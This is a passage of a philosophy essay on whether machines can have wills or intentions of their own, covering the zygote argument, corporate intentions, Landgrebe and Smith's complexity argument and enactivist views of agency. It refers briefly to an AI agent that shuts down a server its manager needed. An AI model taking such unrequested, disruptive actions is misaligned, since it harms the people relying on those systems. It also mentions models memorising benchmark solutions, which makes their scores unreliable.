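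The case counts against the personal source claim because that claim is about intentions. Even people who think Ernie is unfree can agree that he deliberates, decides and votes on purpose, since Mele built this into the story. Diana planned the intention, but Ernie still has it. Their goals can also differ. Diana might want the bridge in order to annoy a rival god, while Ernie wants the children across the river to have a shorter walk to school. So someone can exist for another's purpose and also have purposes of their own. A hammer exists for a purpose and has none of its own, but we know this because hammers have no mental states, not because they have a maker.

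A defender could fall back on a weaker claim, that Ernie intends to vote for the bridge but does so as Diana's instrument. Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, denies that her plan affects Ernie's freedom. He begins with an ordinary couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie when their contraception fails. Fischer thinks the circumstances of the conception clearly do not affect whether Ernie acts freely thirty years later. He thinks the same holds if the couple wanted a child, or even if they chose the moment believing it would lead their son to vote for a bridge. In another version, a robot without conscious states implants the egg after a random number generator has selected Mary. Fischer cannot see what difference it would make if Diana took the robot's place. He admits that people who start with Diana's case may reach the opposite view, and he calls the result a stalemate.

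Kearns presents Mele with a dilemma. If Diana's planning makes Ernie unfree, then Ernie differs from ordinary people, and the case proves nothing about them. If her planning does not make him unfree, she is irrelevant to the argument. Anyone who thinks a machine's purposes belong to its designer has to say the planning matters.

De Marco and Cyr's *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1* discusses two stories that make this doubtful. In the first, psychologists secretly replace the values of a gentle woman, Sally, with those of a murderer while she sleeps, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Many people think that she is not responsible. In the second, a freak electromagnetic storm does the same thing to Natalie. Anyone who excuses Sally will probably excuse Natalie too, although no mind chose Natalie's new values. In both stories, something overrode the values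 the woman already had. This did not happen to Ernie, who never had any other values.

### Agent causation and self-formation

Some philosophers would say that Ernie lacks a power that real sources of action have. Defenders of agent causation, such as Thomas Reid in the eighteenth century and Roderick Chisholm in the twentieth, hold that in a free action the person causes the decision. Desires and thoughts may influence the person but do not cause the decision, and nothing earlier makes the person cause it. Wojtyła similarly describes someone who makes a telephone call happen and could choose not to make it. Ernie lacks this power because the state of the universe before his conception had already settled his vote. If he had it, Diana could not have worked out what he would do. On this view, an intention can begin with a person, whereas a program only passes on the effects of its code and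 inputs.

The British philosopher C. D. Broad objected that a person exists for years before making a decision, so naming the person as its cause does not explain why the decision happened when it did. Defenders can answer that the person's reasons explain the timing without causing the decision. But this answer again raises Davidson's question of what it is to act for one reason when you also have another.

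Landgrebe and Smith are poorly placed to appeal to agent causation anyway. In Dormehl's interview *Why AI will never rule the world* (2022), Smith said that humans have a will but that he and Landgrebe do not know whether it is free. If it is not, human wills may be no different from Ernie's. Agent causation also counts against every deterministic agent, whether evolved or built, so it gives no reason to single out machines for having designers.

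Chance does not supply the missing power either. De Marco and Cyr describe a woman, Paru, whom manipulators change in much the same way as they change Sally. Paru's world is not deterministic, and until the last moment she might kill one neighbour, kill his twin or faint. She kills one of the twins, and she still seems no more responsible than Sally. So Rehak is right that random settings do not make a program's behaviour its own, but the same is true of people.

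Mickelson has another explanation of why Ernie is unfree, which is that he did not create himself, not that determinism is true. Nobody could meet this standard, so Mickelson infers that free will is impossible if the explanation is right. A milder standard requires only that people have had some part in shaping their values. Chuck, the murderer whose values the psychologists copied into Sally, enjoyed torturing animals when he was younger, but not wholeheartedly. He freely set out to become wholehearted about it, and he succeeded. Chuck's values seem more his own than Sally's seem hers, although the values are the same. But Ernie could also meet the milder standard, because he has had thirty years to work on his character, and Diana could have planned that too. A machine that assessed and revised its own goals might also meet the milder standard.

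Ernie seems to differ from the server agent in what happens after the designer's work is over. Diana makes an egg and then leaves him alone. By the time of the vote, Ernie has many purposes, and if she told him to vote against the bridge, he would weigh her request against them. The manager can change the agent's goal by typing a sentence, and the agent will normally take up the new task whatever the old one was. Rehak says that manufacturers and operators modify AI systems that fail to serve their purposes, and takes this as a sign that the systems are tools. This is better evidence that they are tools than the fact that somebody designed them. But it concerns who controls a system now, which could change while the system's origin stayed the same.

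### Chimpanzees and the meaning of "person"

Landgrebe and Smith accept that chimpanzees have a will. Scheler held that only persons have a will, and he did not count chimpanzees as persons. If chimpanzees have a will and a will involves intentions, then either some intentions do not come from persons or "person" must have a broader meaning than Scheler gave it.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith draw on Scheler and Edmund Husserl to distinguish two aspects of intelligence. Primal intelligence lets humans and other higher animals adapt to new situations. Only humans have objectifying intelligence, which lets them step back from their surroundings and see themselves, other people and things as objects with their own properties. A chimpanzee that stacks boxes to reach fruit shows primal intelligence. If it also has a will, a will does not require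 objectifying intelligence.

In 2009, Mathias Osvath reported that a chimpanzee in a Swedish zoo calmly gathered stones in the morning, before the zoo opened, and threw them at visitors hours later. This is hard to reconcile with Scheler's view that chimpanzees only follow their changing impulses, a view Landgrebe and Smith could adopt.

Alternatively, if chimpanzees count as persons for this purpose, "person" means whatever humans and chimpanzees share and machines lack, and the obvious candidates are consciousness and life. Landgrebe and Smith inferred consciousness from will in their reply to Søgaard, which suggests they think consciousness is what matters. Life alone is not enough, since a bacterium is alive and presumably wills nothing. Whether life is necessary depends partly on whether something could be conscious without being alive. Landgrebe and Smith reply that nobody could build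 such a thing, but this point about engineering does not explain what a will is.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) also cannot appeal to a spirit that enters nature from outside, because in *Why machines will still not rule the world* they describe their position as a version of strict materialism and deny ever suggesting that intelligence involves something non-physical. On this view, persons are physical systems of a special kind, and anyone who claims that only persons originate intentions still has to say which feature of those systems matters. Being too complex to model cannot be the whole answer, because Landgrebe and Smith say that all inanimate nature is too complex to model, and this includes things without a will, such as thunderstorms.

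### A warehouse that no director wants

People readily say that a company intends to close a factory, though a company has neither a body nor a mind in the ordinary sense. Fourie describes a debate among philosophers over whether this is literally true. Peter French thought it could be, because a company has an internal decision structure. Its organisation chart and rules for making decisions combine what many people intend and do into a decision of the company. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members. In his view, the company carries out their intentions, though it also shapes them. He later added that only individual people have intrinsic intentionality, because only they have conscious minds in which beliefs and purposes literally reside. Companies have intentions only in the as-if sense, either by analogy with people or because somebody has declared, often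 in law, that we are to treat them as if they had intentions.

Christian List, building on a theory he developed with Philip Pettit, takes the opposite view. He defines an intentional agent as something that has states representing how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. The definition does not mention consciousness. List holds that suitably organised firms, courts and states really are agents, because social scientists could not otherwise make sense of what they do.

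List and Pettit also worked on a puzzle about voting. Suppose a company will buy a warehouse only if demand will grow, the price is fair and the bank will lend. Its three directors vote on each condition and have agreed to do whatever the answers imply.

| | Will demand grow? | Is the price fair? | Will the bank lend? | Buy the warehouse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
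| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The board, by majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every director thinks that the company should not buy the warehouse, but the company buys it. If the company intends to buy it, that intention did not begin as any director's intention. Velasquez could rightly reply that the directors intended to follow their rule, that whoever signs the contract intends to sign it, and that people therefore performed every action involved. But the directors are in much the same position as the manager whose agent shut down the server behind the quarterly report. They agreed to a procedure that led to something none of them had set out to achieve.

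The comparison supports machine intentions less than it may seem to. In this company every step passes through a conscious person, whereas the server agent can work all night without anyone watching. So a person could accept that the company intends to buy the warehouse and still hold that intentions require conscious beings. List does not impose that condition, and he thinks that biological, social and electronic systems can all be agents. Velasquez's reason for denying that companies have intentions applies equally to any machine without a conscious mind. Someone who says that a company has intentions purely because of how it reaches decisions would find it harder to justify denying them to a machine because it feels nothing.

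## The argument that a mind with a will cannot be modelled mathematically

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument against machine minds is mathematical, and it does not depend on whose purposes a machine serves. In steps, it runs as follows:

1. A mind is a set of capacities of a complex system. Thinking, understanding and willing are things that a living body does, in surroundings that are complex systems too.
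2. No complex system has a model that is both adequate and synoptic. An adequate model is accurate enough for the task, and a synoptic model covers the whole system.
3. Engineers need such a model to build a machine with the same capacities, because a computer runs algorithms and an algorithm puts a mathematical model to work.
4. So nobody can engineer a machine with a mind, or one with a will.

Landgrebe and Smith wrote explicitly in 2023 that will and consciousness are also impossible to model mathematically, and that a machine can emulate only what mathematics can model. They did not add a separate mathematical argument about the will, so their case against machines having a will is only as strong as their general case against machines having minds.

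According to the University at Buffalo, Landgrebe and Smith think nobody could engineer a machine to rival a crow. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2021) makes the same claim about bees. Hawley (2022), in *WHiP-The Philosophers*, quotes their statement that no solution exists "for a priori reasons of mathematics", whatever the data or hardware. Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument in the second edition of their book in 2025, and in 2026 they described it as a claim about which models are available. They accept that a complex system might be computable if someone knew its equations and starting state, but they think nobody can find these out.

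### Seven properties of complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith call every machine a logic system, meaning that people can predict its behaviour from a model. Some natural systems come close, such as the planets when we consider only how they attract each other. Complex systems have at least one of seven properties, and Landgrebe and Smith think human intelligence has all seven.

| Property | What it means | Example |
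|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary character | Parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear | A language gains and loses words |
| Element-dependent interactions | What two parts do to each other depends on what kinds of part they are | An enzyme acts only on certain molecules, whereas gravity acts on anything with mass |
| Force overlay | Several basic physical forces act at once | Gravity pulls on a person's blood while electrical forces hold its molecules together |
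| Non-ergodicity | An average over all possible states does not tell you what one history will be like | Groups of children form and dissolve in a playground |
| Drivenness | A supply of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium | The sun drives the weather |
| Context-dependence | New surroundings change how the parts behave | A housefly moves erratically behind a window pane |
| Chaos | Tiny differences at the start become large ones later | Weather forecasts fail after a week or two |

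Researchers have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of a roundworm, one such system, but according to Astral Codex Ten they still cannot model its behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith give the even simpler example of an archaeum, a single-celled organism in which more than 100,000 biomolecules interact and change to keep it alive. They also distinguish the drivenness of living things from that of storms or engines. An archaeum makes its own energy-storing molecules and uses them to survive and reproduce, as Hawley reports, while an inanimate system only receives energy from outside.

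But a single property is a poor test of whether a system is complex. A laptop, for example, needs a supply of energy, and gravity, electromagnetism and the nuclear forces all act inside it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that they classify a device by how it performs its main function. On this view, the pistons of a steam engine form a logic system even though the heat flow in its boiler is complex, and a nuclear reactor is a logic system until it gets out of control.

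This is reasonable, but it raises the same question about bodies. Perhaps someone could model willing without modelling everything else that a body does. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, asked what turbulence has to do with thinking. Landgrebe and Smith replied that the blood vessels supplying the brain are full of turbulence, and that the electric currents in the brain resemble it. But a computer also depends on the turbulent air from its fan, and nobody includes that air in a description of the computer's software. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that turbulence is part of how people think and will, and not just part of what keeps them alive.

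### Two small systems with exact models

Two examples show what chaos and non-ergodicity rule out. For the first, take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1−x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, the sequence continues 0.84, 0.5376, 0.994, 0.022. There is nothing random about it, but it is chaotic. If x = sin²θ, then 4x(1−x) = sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in the angle. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ in the starting value of x therefore doubles on average at each step. After 33 steps it has grown to about

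10⁻¹⁰ × 2³³ ≈ 0.86

which is most of the range that x can take. By then the forecast is worthless. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely would only extend it by about ten steps.

Over a long run, however, the sequence is regular. For almost every starting value, the share of steps on which x lies below a number a approaches (2/π) arcsin √a. So x is below 0.1 on about 20% of steps, above 0.9 on another 20%, and between 0.4 and 0.6 on only 13%. Someone who cannot predict where x will be at step 50 can still predict how often it will fall in any part of its range over a million steps.

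This makes the sequence ergodic, meaning that the average along one history approaches the average over all possible states:

(1/n) × [f(x₀) + f(x₁) + … + f(xₙ₋₁)] → E[f]

Here f is whatever quantity one measures at each step, n is the number of steps, and E[f] is the expected value of f under the long-run distribution.

Landgrebe and Smith illustrate non-ergodicity with a bet from the physicist Ole Peters. A coin toss decides whether a player's money grows by 50% or shrinks by 40%. The expected gain per round is 5% (½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05). But a player who wins once and loses once has 90% of the original money left (1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9), which is a loss of about 5% per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

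If a large number of players start with £100 each, the expected holding after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but the typical player has 52 pence and only about one in seven is ahead. A few enormous winners account for the high average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to an individual player over time. The bet is non-ergodic, and a program of a few lines can simulate it.

According to Landgrebe and Smith, chaos or non-ergodicity alone makes a system complex. Yet a chaotic or non-ergodic system can have a complete model that fits on one line. Chaos prevents people from predicting a system's particular history far ahead, but building a mind may not require this.

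Landgrebe and Smith reply that the bet does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. In 2021 they said that nobody could deduce laws by watching a non-ergodic system such as a playground, however long they watched. That claim is much stronger than their formal definition supports, because the bet meets the definition and follows an obvious law.

In both examples, the set of states the system could be in, called its phase space, is fixed. For x it is the numbers from 0 to 1, and for the bet it is the amounts of money a player could have. But a child who learns to play tag starts behaving in a new way, and a model made before then has no variable for who is "it", so it can suddenly go wrong when that starts to matter. This is the strongest part of Landgrebe and Smith's case, and the biologists Robert Rosen and Stuart Kauffman have made related arguments about organisms.

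However, Landgrebe and Smith also say that a system's variables depend on how someone models it. The child had muscles and nerves before learning the game, and being "it" is a new description of what some of them are doing. A computer's memory has a fixed number of bits, but they might hold payroll records one year and a game with players and alliances the next. The useful descriptions of the bits change even though their possible states do not. To treat the child differently, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that no fixed set of variables describes the child at any level. They could point out that a growing body takes in new matter, but people also add disks to computers.

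### Whether an approximate model would do

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Buffalo, objects that "cannot" has two meanings in this argument. It may mean that nobody currently knows how to model a mind, or that no method could exist. Mathematicians can prove claims of the second kind. For example, no program can correctly determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith cite this as an example of the impossibility they mean, but Rapaport finds no comparable proof about minds in their book. They rely instead on the failures of existing methods and on the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who they say ruled out the mathematical revolution that would be needed. Rapaport remarks that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

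Landgrebe and Smith's more recent statements support this reading. They write that simulating a brain would require the initial state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles and a description of the surroundings, and that nobody can measure all this. They add that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one history of a non-ergodic system and could not predict an open environment. That is true, but each person also has only one history of a brain reacting to events.

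Rapaport also thinks that an approximate model might be enough. The book sets the reliability of mathematical proof as the standard for self-driving cars, but human drivers fall well short of that. Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that they had never asked for a perfect emulation. They said that nobody understands how even a parrot deals with a new situation while foraging, so nobody knows how to emulate it at any level of exactness. This reply again concerns what people currently know. It also fits poorly with the book's definition of an adequate model, which allows errors that do not matter for the task. Under that definition, a claim that a system has no adequate model must specify what the model is for.

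In *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) distinguishes copying a particular mind from building something of the same kind, and illustrates the difference with hurricanes. Nobody can model a storm now at sea well enough to predict to the minute when it will reach land, but people can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do. In the same way, an artificial mind need not match any actual person to have human-level intelligence.

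Simon (2024) also draws a comparison with the drum machines of the 1980s in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*. People made music with them even though they could not reproduce all the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Landgrebe and Smith answered that something can produce output resembling a complex system's without being a complex system. Simon can accept this, since he requires only that the artificial mind be intelligent, not that it be as complex as a human.

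Simon's two comparisons suggest different answers about the will. A simulated hurricane does not make anything wet, but a drum machine produces real music. A simulated will would be like the hurricane if willing is a biological process, and like the music if willing consists in a certain organisation. The mathematics of complex systems does not settle which view of willing is right.

Simon also reconstructs an argument that brains are not computers because people cope with complex surroundings that nobody can model adequately, whereas a computer could cope only by modelling them. Simon replies that people mostly muddle through. For example, they cannot forecast the weather a month ahead, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. People do not cope if coping means doing as well as a perfect model would allow. If muddling through is enough, a computer may be able to do it too.

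Landgrebe and Smith agreed that this argument fails but denied having made it. They also called its first premise false, presumably by mistake, since it is their own claim that some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic model. In 2021 they had made a very similar argument about self-driving cars. They wrote that a car in downtown San Francisco may meet a situation with features missing from its training data, such as a flock of low-flying birds just as a child runs after a ball. They concluded that nobody could engineer a car to deal with such surroundings as well as people do. But human drivers have no complete model of the traffic either, so the lack of one is not enough to show that a machine must fail. Since 2023, Waymo has carried paying passengers through San Francisco without a driver, though its remote staff can advise a car that meets something unusual.

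### Training a network without a model of its behaviour

The reviewer at Astral Codex Ten remarks that people build things they don't understand all the time. An engineer who designs a bridge calculates in advance how it will carry its load, but people can train a neural network without a model of the behaviour they want. They choose a structure with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, and a way to score its output. A program then repeatedly changes the parameters a little in whichever direction improves the score. Whoever trains the network needs to understand this procedure, but can train it to translate without being able to write down how a good translator chooses words.

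Landgrebe and Smith anticipated this objection. They say that a trained network is still a logic system because it is an algorithm, even if it has 175 billion parameters like the language model GPT-3. They call the result of training "implicit" mathematics, in contrast to equations that a mathematician works out by thinking. A mathematical model therefore exists after training, but it is the network itself. Engineers obtain it by building the machine, so they could not have needed it beforehand.

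Landgrebe and Smith made the requirement less clear in a 2024 article replying to critics. They wrote that engineers can meet a set of requirements only if a mathematical model lets them predict the device's behaviour. Later they wrote that a machine needs some way of testing it, which need not be mathematical, because nobody has a mathematical model of how tyres slow a car by friction. If testing is enough for tyres, Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why it could never be enough for a mind.

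Landgrebe and Smith have a better argument about data. A network that makes few errors in training will probably make few errors later if the new cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely as before. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human beings and their surroundings keep producing cases from outside the old distribution, so success in training doesn't guarantee success later. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe (2019) had already used the limits of learned models to argue that no machine could master human dialogue in general, though it might manage in restricted settings.

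They are right that the guarantee no longer holds. But people have no guarantee either, since they also learn from a past that differs from the future. How badly a system does after a change depends on what changed and what the system learned, so it has to be tested. Non-ergodicity by itself also doesn't make old data useless. Someone who watched a few thousand rounds of Peters's bet could estimate the odds well, and the odds would stay the same. The argument depends on rules or variables that change, as when the child learns tag.

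Defenders of neural networks sometimes claim too much as well when they appeal to the universal approximation theorem. The theorem implies that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith rightly answer that training may never find such a network. They also say that the theorem assumes a fixed function, while people change. A single function can describe changing behaviour if its input includes the whole history, as in the textbook definition of an agent. But histories can grow without limit, so the theorem does not directly apply.

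Evolution is the clearest case of minds arising without a model. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that if evolution could produce intelligence, people can too. Landgrebe and Smith answered that nobody knows how to engineer the drive to survive, and that imitating evolution would be harder than imitating intelligence. They may be right about evolution as a whole, but training a network is a much narrower process. Chimpanzees came to have wills without anyone first modelling the will, so Landgrebe and Smith have to show why people would need such a model to make something with a will.

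Simon goes further and argues that neural networks have several of the seven properties, especially during training. Their parameters change, and different kinds of layer do different jobs. Training is non-ergodic because it can get stuck in one region of possible settings and never reach the others, and a tiny difference can sometimes decide where it gets stuck. Simon's case for force overlay and drivenness is weaker, because he has to count forces and energy inside a simulated world. The number of parameters is also usually fixed, so a network does not obviously have a changing phase space. But if one property is enough to make a system complex, Landgrebe and Smith cannot also say that no machine has any of them.

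### What counts as a machine

Schulz and Hastings, in *What is a machine?*, agree with Landgrebe and Smith that nobody can design an emulation of a human brain. But they object that Landgrebe and Smith seem to define a machine as something whose outputs its engineers know, intend and can predict from a model. A mind is not predictable in this way, so no machine could have one, but only because of how "machine" is defined.

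Schulz and Hastings imagine an ancient civilisation of inorganic beings who build self-copying cells out of carbon compounds. The cells drift through space, reach the Earth and evolve into us. They think the story is very improbable but not impossible. They propose defining a machine as something that has specialised parts, consumes energy when it runs, serves a purpose, and either is an artefact or has evolved from one. The people in the story are machines by this definition, and they also have minds.

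Landgrebe and Smith replied that they do not claim in their book that engineers must know a machine's outputs. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan and create for some intended behaviour, which does not always occur. They said that a machine cannot evolve because people engineer it from a model with a constant phase space. They also dismissed the imagined machines as close to science fiction.

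This clears up a misreading, but Schulz and Hastings's problem remains. Suppose people made devices that copied themselves with small errors, and the descendants eventually acquired wills. Landgrebe and Smith could say that nobody will make such devices, but that is a prediction about technology and needs evidence. Or they could say that the descendants would no longer be machines. Then no machine would have a will, but that would leave open whether people can create something that has one. Schulz and Hastings also mention a real borderline case, DishBrain, in which researchers used feedback to train about 800,000 living human neurons in a dish to play Pong. People assembled this system but did not design its neurons from a model.

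### AI and new problems in 2026

In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than people, is not more intelligent than people, because it cannot find new solutions to problems it has not encountered before. They also said that ChatGPT can respond only to prompts related to its training material. In October 2026 they still predicted that machines would fail on sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) absent from their training data.

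They had good reasons to distrust high test scores. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a popular programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several companies could also reproduce some of the solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a successor test that used unpublished code. Comparable models had scored above 70% on the original test, but its problems were easier.

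A model cannot solve an open problem in mathematics by recalling the answer, because no answer is known. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. This exponent measures how fast the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. According to a report by Andreas Maier, many researchers had expected the answer to be 2.

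On 2 December Anthropic posted a paper in which its model Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the subspace containing only zero. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Computer proof checkers accepted a formal version of the argument.

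ARC-AGI-3 tests how players handle unfamiliar situations. It puts them into small game-like worlds without instructions, so they have to discover how each world works and what counts as winning. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every world and the leading AI models scored under 1%. By November, according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models.

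Landgrebe and Smith could object that developers had eight months to prepare for this type of test, and that a measure loses its value once people aim at it, but this objection does not apply to the proofs. For those, they could answer that mathematics suits logic systems because its rules do not change and a computer can check the result, whereas nobody can check a decision in a playground that way. This answer would protect their view about open environments, but they would have to give up the claim that AI cannot solve new problems. They could also appeal to Scheler's definition of practical intelligence, which excludes trial and error, but then a great deal of human mathematics would not count as intelligent either.

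The argument from complexity was supposed to show that artificial systems can neither solve new problems nor have a will. Models have since solved new problems in mathematics, so the argument gives us less reason to believe its conclusion about the will. But the results are not evidence that the models have wills. People had already posed the mathematical problems. In ARC-AGI-3 a model has to find out what counts as winning, but someone can learn what counts as winning at chess without being set on winning. If chimpanzees have wills, a will doesn't require the ability to solve new problems this hard, because no chimpanzee could follow these proofs.

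## The argument that only living things have goals of their own

Some biologists and philosophers think that a bacterium has a goal of its own and that even the best AI systems do not. Unlike a stone, which goes on existing without doing anything, a bacterium has to take in food, rebuild its molecules and repair its membrane, or it dies. So some things in its surroundings are good for it and others are bad, whether or not anyone is there to judge. The philosopher Hans Jonas wrote in 1968 that for a metabolism, "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". Scheler also traced goals back to life, but he relied on a vital impulse with an inner side, whereas the writers in this tradition start from the chemistry that keeps an organism alive.

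A goal in this sense is different from an intention, since nobody thinks a bacterium intends things the way a person does. Intending also doesn't seem to require a goal of one's own, because a technician can intend to lower a bill even if lowering it was the manager's idea.

### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this idea into a test. Fourie calls it the most widely used formulation among enactivists, who think that minds arise from how living bodies interact with their surroundings. Under this test, an agent must meet three conditions.

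The first condition is individuality, meaning the system marks itself off from its surroundings. An office worker can count a desk, a lamp and a computer as one "workplace", but could just as well leave out the lamp. A cell's reactions make its membrane, and the membrane holds those reactions together, so the cell has a boundary without anyone drawing one. Barandiaran and colleagues add that if every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, the observer would need another observer, and so on. But this shows only that some agents must draw their own boundaries.

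The second condition is normativity. The system must have norms that come from its own conditions of existence, so that it can succeed or fail by its own standard. A bacterium can fail in this sense by not finding food, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body, but they are not actions because the person has no norm by which they succeed or fail.

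The third is interactional asymmetry, meaning that the system actively regulates its exchange with its surroundings. A kitten benefits when its mother warms it, but the mother is the one acting. Supplying the energy cannot be what makes the difference, because a gliding bird acts while the wind does most of the work. In simplified form, the proposal is:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Δp = H(S)

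Here S is the state of the system and E is the state of its surroundings. In the first two lines, each affects how the other changes. In the third, the system can also change p, a condition under which they affect each other. Someone who dives off a cliff falls just like someone who slips, but the diver's own muscles changed p by ending the contact with the ground. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller can often choose what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, which is awkward for a test that is supposed to work without an observer.

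### A bacterium, a thermostat and a language model

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism builds its membrane and its flagella, the whip-like threads that drive it. The bacterium adjusts how often the flagella reverse their rotation, which on average takes it to places with more sugar, and the sugar keeps its metabolism running.

A thermostat regulates its exchange with the room by turning the heating on and off, but a factory made its casing and a householder chose the temperature. If the room gets too cold, the thermostat is not harmed. Barandiaran and colleagues explicitly exclude systems that only satisfy a norm set by someone else. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) notes that people can still describe a thermostat as intending to keep a room warm without believing that it has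 any intentions.

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) applied the conditions to language models and concluded that they are not autonomous agents. They found it hard to say what the individual would be. It could be the text passing through the model, the network of operations or the hardware, but the model neither produces nor maintains any of these. Language models also fail the normativity condition, because engineers choose the measure of error used in training and a bad answer does not put the model at risk. The result for asymmetry is more mixed, because a prompt starts the model, but each word it produces becomes part of its input and affects what it produces next. Memory, planning and tools increase this influence, so the agent that shut down the idle servers comes closer to meeting the asymmetry condition than a plain chatbot does.

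Some of Barandiaran and Almendros's evidence is out of date. They write that a model never notices its own mistakes unless someone prompts it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained mainly on rewards for correct answers had learned to stop partway through a problem and recheck its steps. But DeepSeek's engineers chose what to reward, so Barandiaran and Almendros could still say that the standard came from outside the model.

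### Jaeger's case that AI is only mimicry

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), the biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger proposes dropping the term "AI agent" because, he argues, an algorithm either acts on behalf of a real agent or does not act at all. He bases this claim on three differences between organisms and algorithms.

One difference between organisms and machines, according to Jaeger, is that organisms manufacture themselves, so their first goal is to stay alive and nobody had to give it to them. Another is that engineers separate software from hardware so that one computer can run many programs, whereas a cell has no such separation, since the enzymes that read its genes are themselves products of those genes. Jaeger also contrasts the "small world" of an algorithm, where people have defined every variable and problem in advance, with the "large world"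 of an organism, which must work out for itself what is relevant.

Jaeger can explain why Ernie, the man whom the goddess Diana designed to cast one vote, has goals of his own while the server agent does not. Ernie is alive and has needs, and on this view those needs are his own whatever Diana planned. The personal source claim had trouble with this case because, according to that claim, whether a purpose is someone's own depends on where it came from.

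### Rosen's loop

Jaeger draws on the American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that an organism is "closed to efficient causation". An efficient cause is whatever brings a change about, as opposed to the material it works on. In a car factory, steel is a material and the welding robots are among the efficient causes, but the factory does not make those robots. According to Rosen, an organism produces every efficient cause at work within it.

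The loop begins when enzymes and other cell machinery turn food into the substances the cell consists of. Enzymes wear out, so the cell needs a repair process that makes new ones from those substances. The repair process must itself be renewed, and if each process needed another to replace it, there would be no end to them. Rosen avoided this by having the substances made from food also renew the repair process, which closes the loop.

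Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, write the loop as three equations:

B = f(A)

f = Φ(B)

Φ = B(f)

A is the food, f is the metabolic machinery, B is what it produces and Φ is the repair process. Each of f, Φ and B is a product in one equation and a producer in another. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010) say in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* that it is uncontroversial that an organism must make its own catalysts. It is less clear how Rosen closed the loop. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) argues that the last step is a postulate about organisms and does not follow from the rest of his model.

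Rosen concluded that no Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, could simulate such a system. According to *Closing the Loop* (2024), he thought that models which compute one step after another could not capture self-reference. His argument depends on the structure of computation, unlike Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity, which depends on what people can measure and model.

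### Computing the loop

Mossio and colleagues replied with the lambda-calculus, a formal language that can compute exactly what Turing machines can. In this language the same expression can be a function, the input to a function or the result of one, which is what Rosen's loop requires. Substituting the first and third equations into the second gives:

f = ((f(A))(f))(f(A))

This equation is circular because f is on both sides, but circularity alone doesn't make the loop impossible to compute. The lambda-calculus has a general method for solving any equation of the form f = M(f).

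The three equations have a very simple solution in which f, Φ and B are all the same function, one that returns itself whatever its input. A programmer could write this function in one line, and nobody would think it was alive. The equations therefore cannot be what computers are unable to handle about life, and they leave out most of what makes something an organism. Mossio and colleagues also suspect that closure does not capture everything important about life, and they allow that a fuller definition might be harder to compute.

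Rosen's defenders can appeal to his distinction between a simulation and a model, which must have the same pattern of efficient causes as the thing it models. In a Turing machine the only efficient cause is the head that reads and writes symbols, and no computer builds its own reading head by running a program. Simulated enzymes are only data that the processor changes. Mossio and colleagues accept this and agree that life is not computable in this sense. They claim only that a computer can simulate the loop. Jaeger also grants that programs can imitate self-manufacture, but thinks any simulation of an organism will be incomplete.

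*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends Rosen with proofs by his former student Aloisius Louie. It argues that closure is all or nothing, and that adding mechanical parts to a system will never produce it. Similarly, short straight lines can approximate a curve as closely as you like, but they do not make the curve straight. Even if the mathematics is right, it doesn't show which physical objects have the closed structure. Ruling out machines would require showing that things built from metal and silicon can never make one another in a loop.

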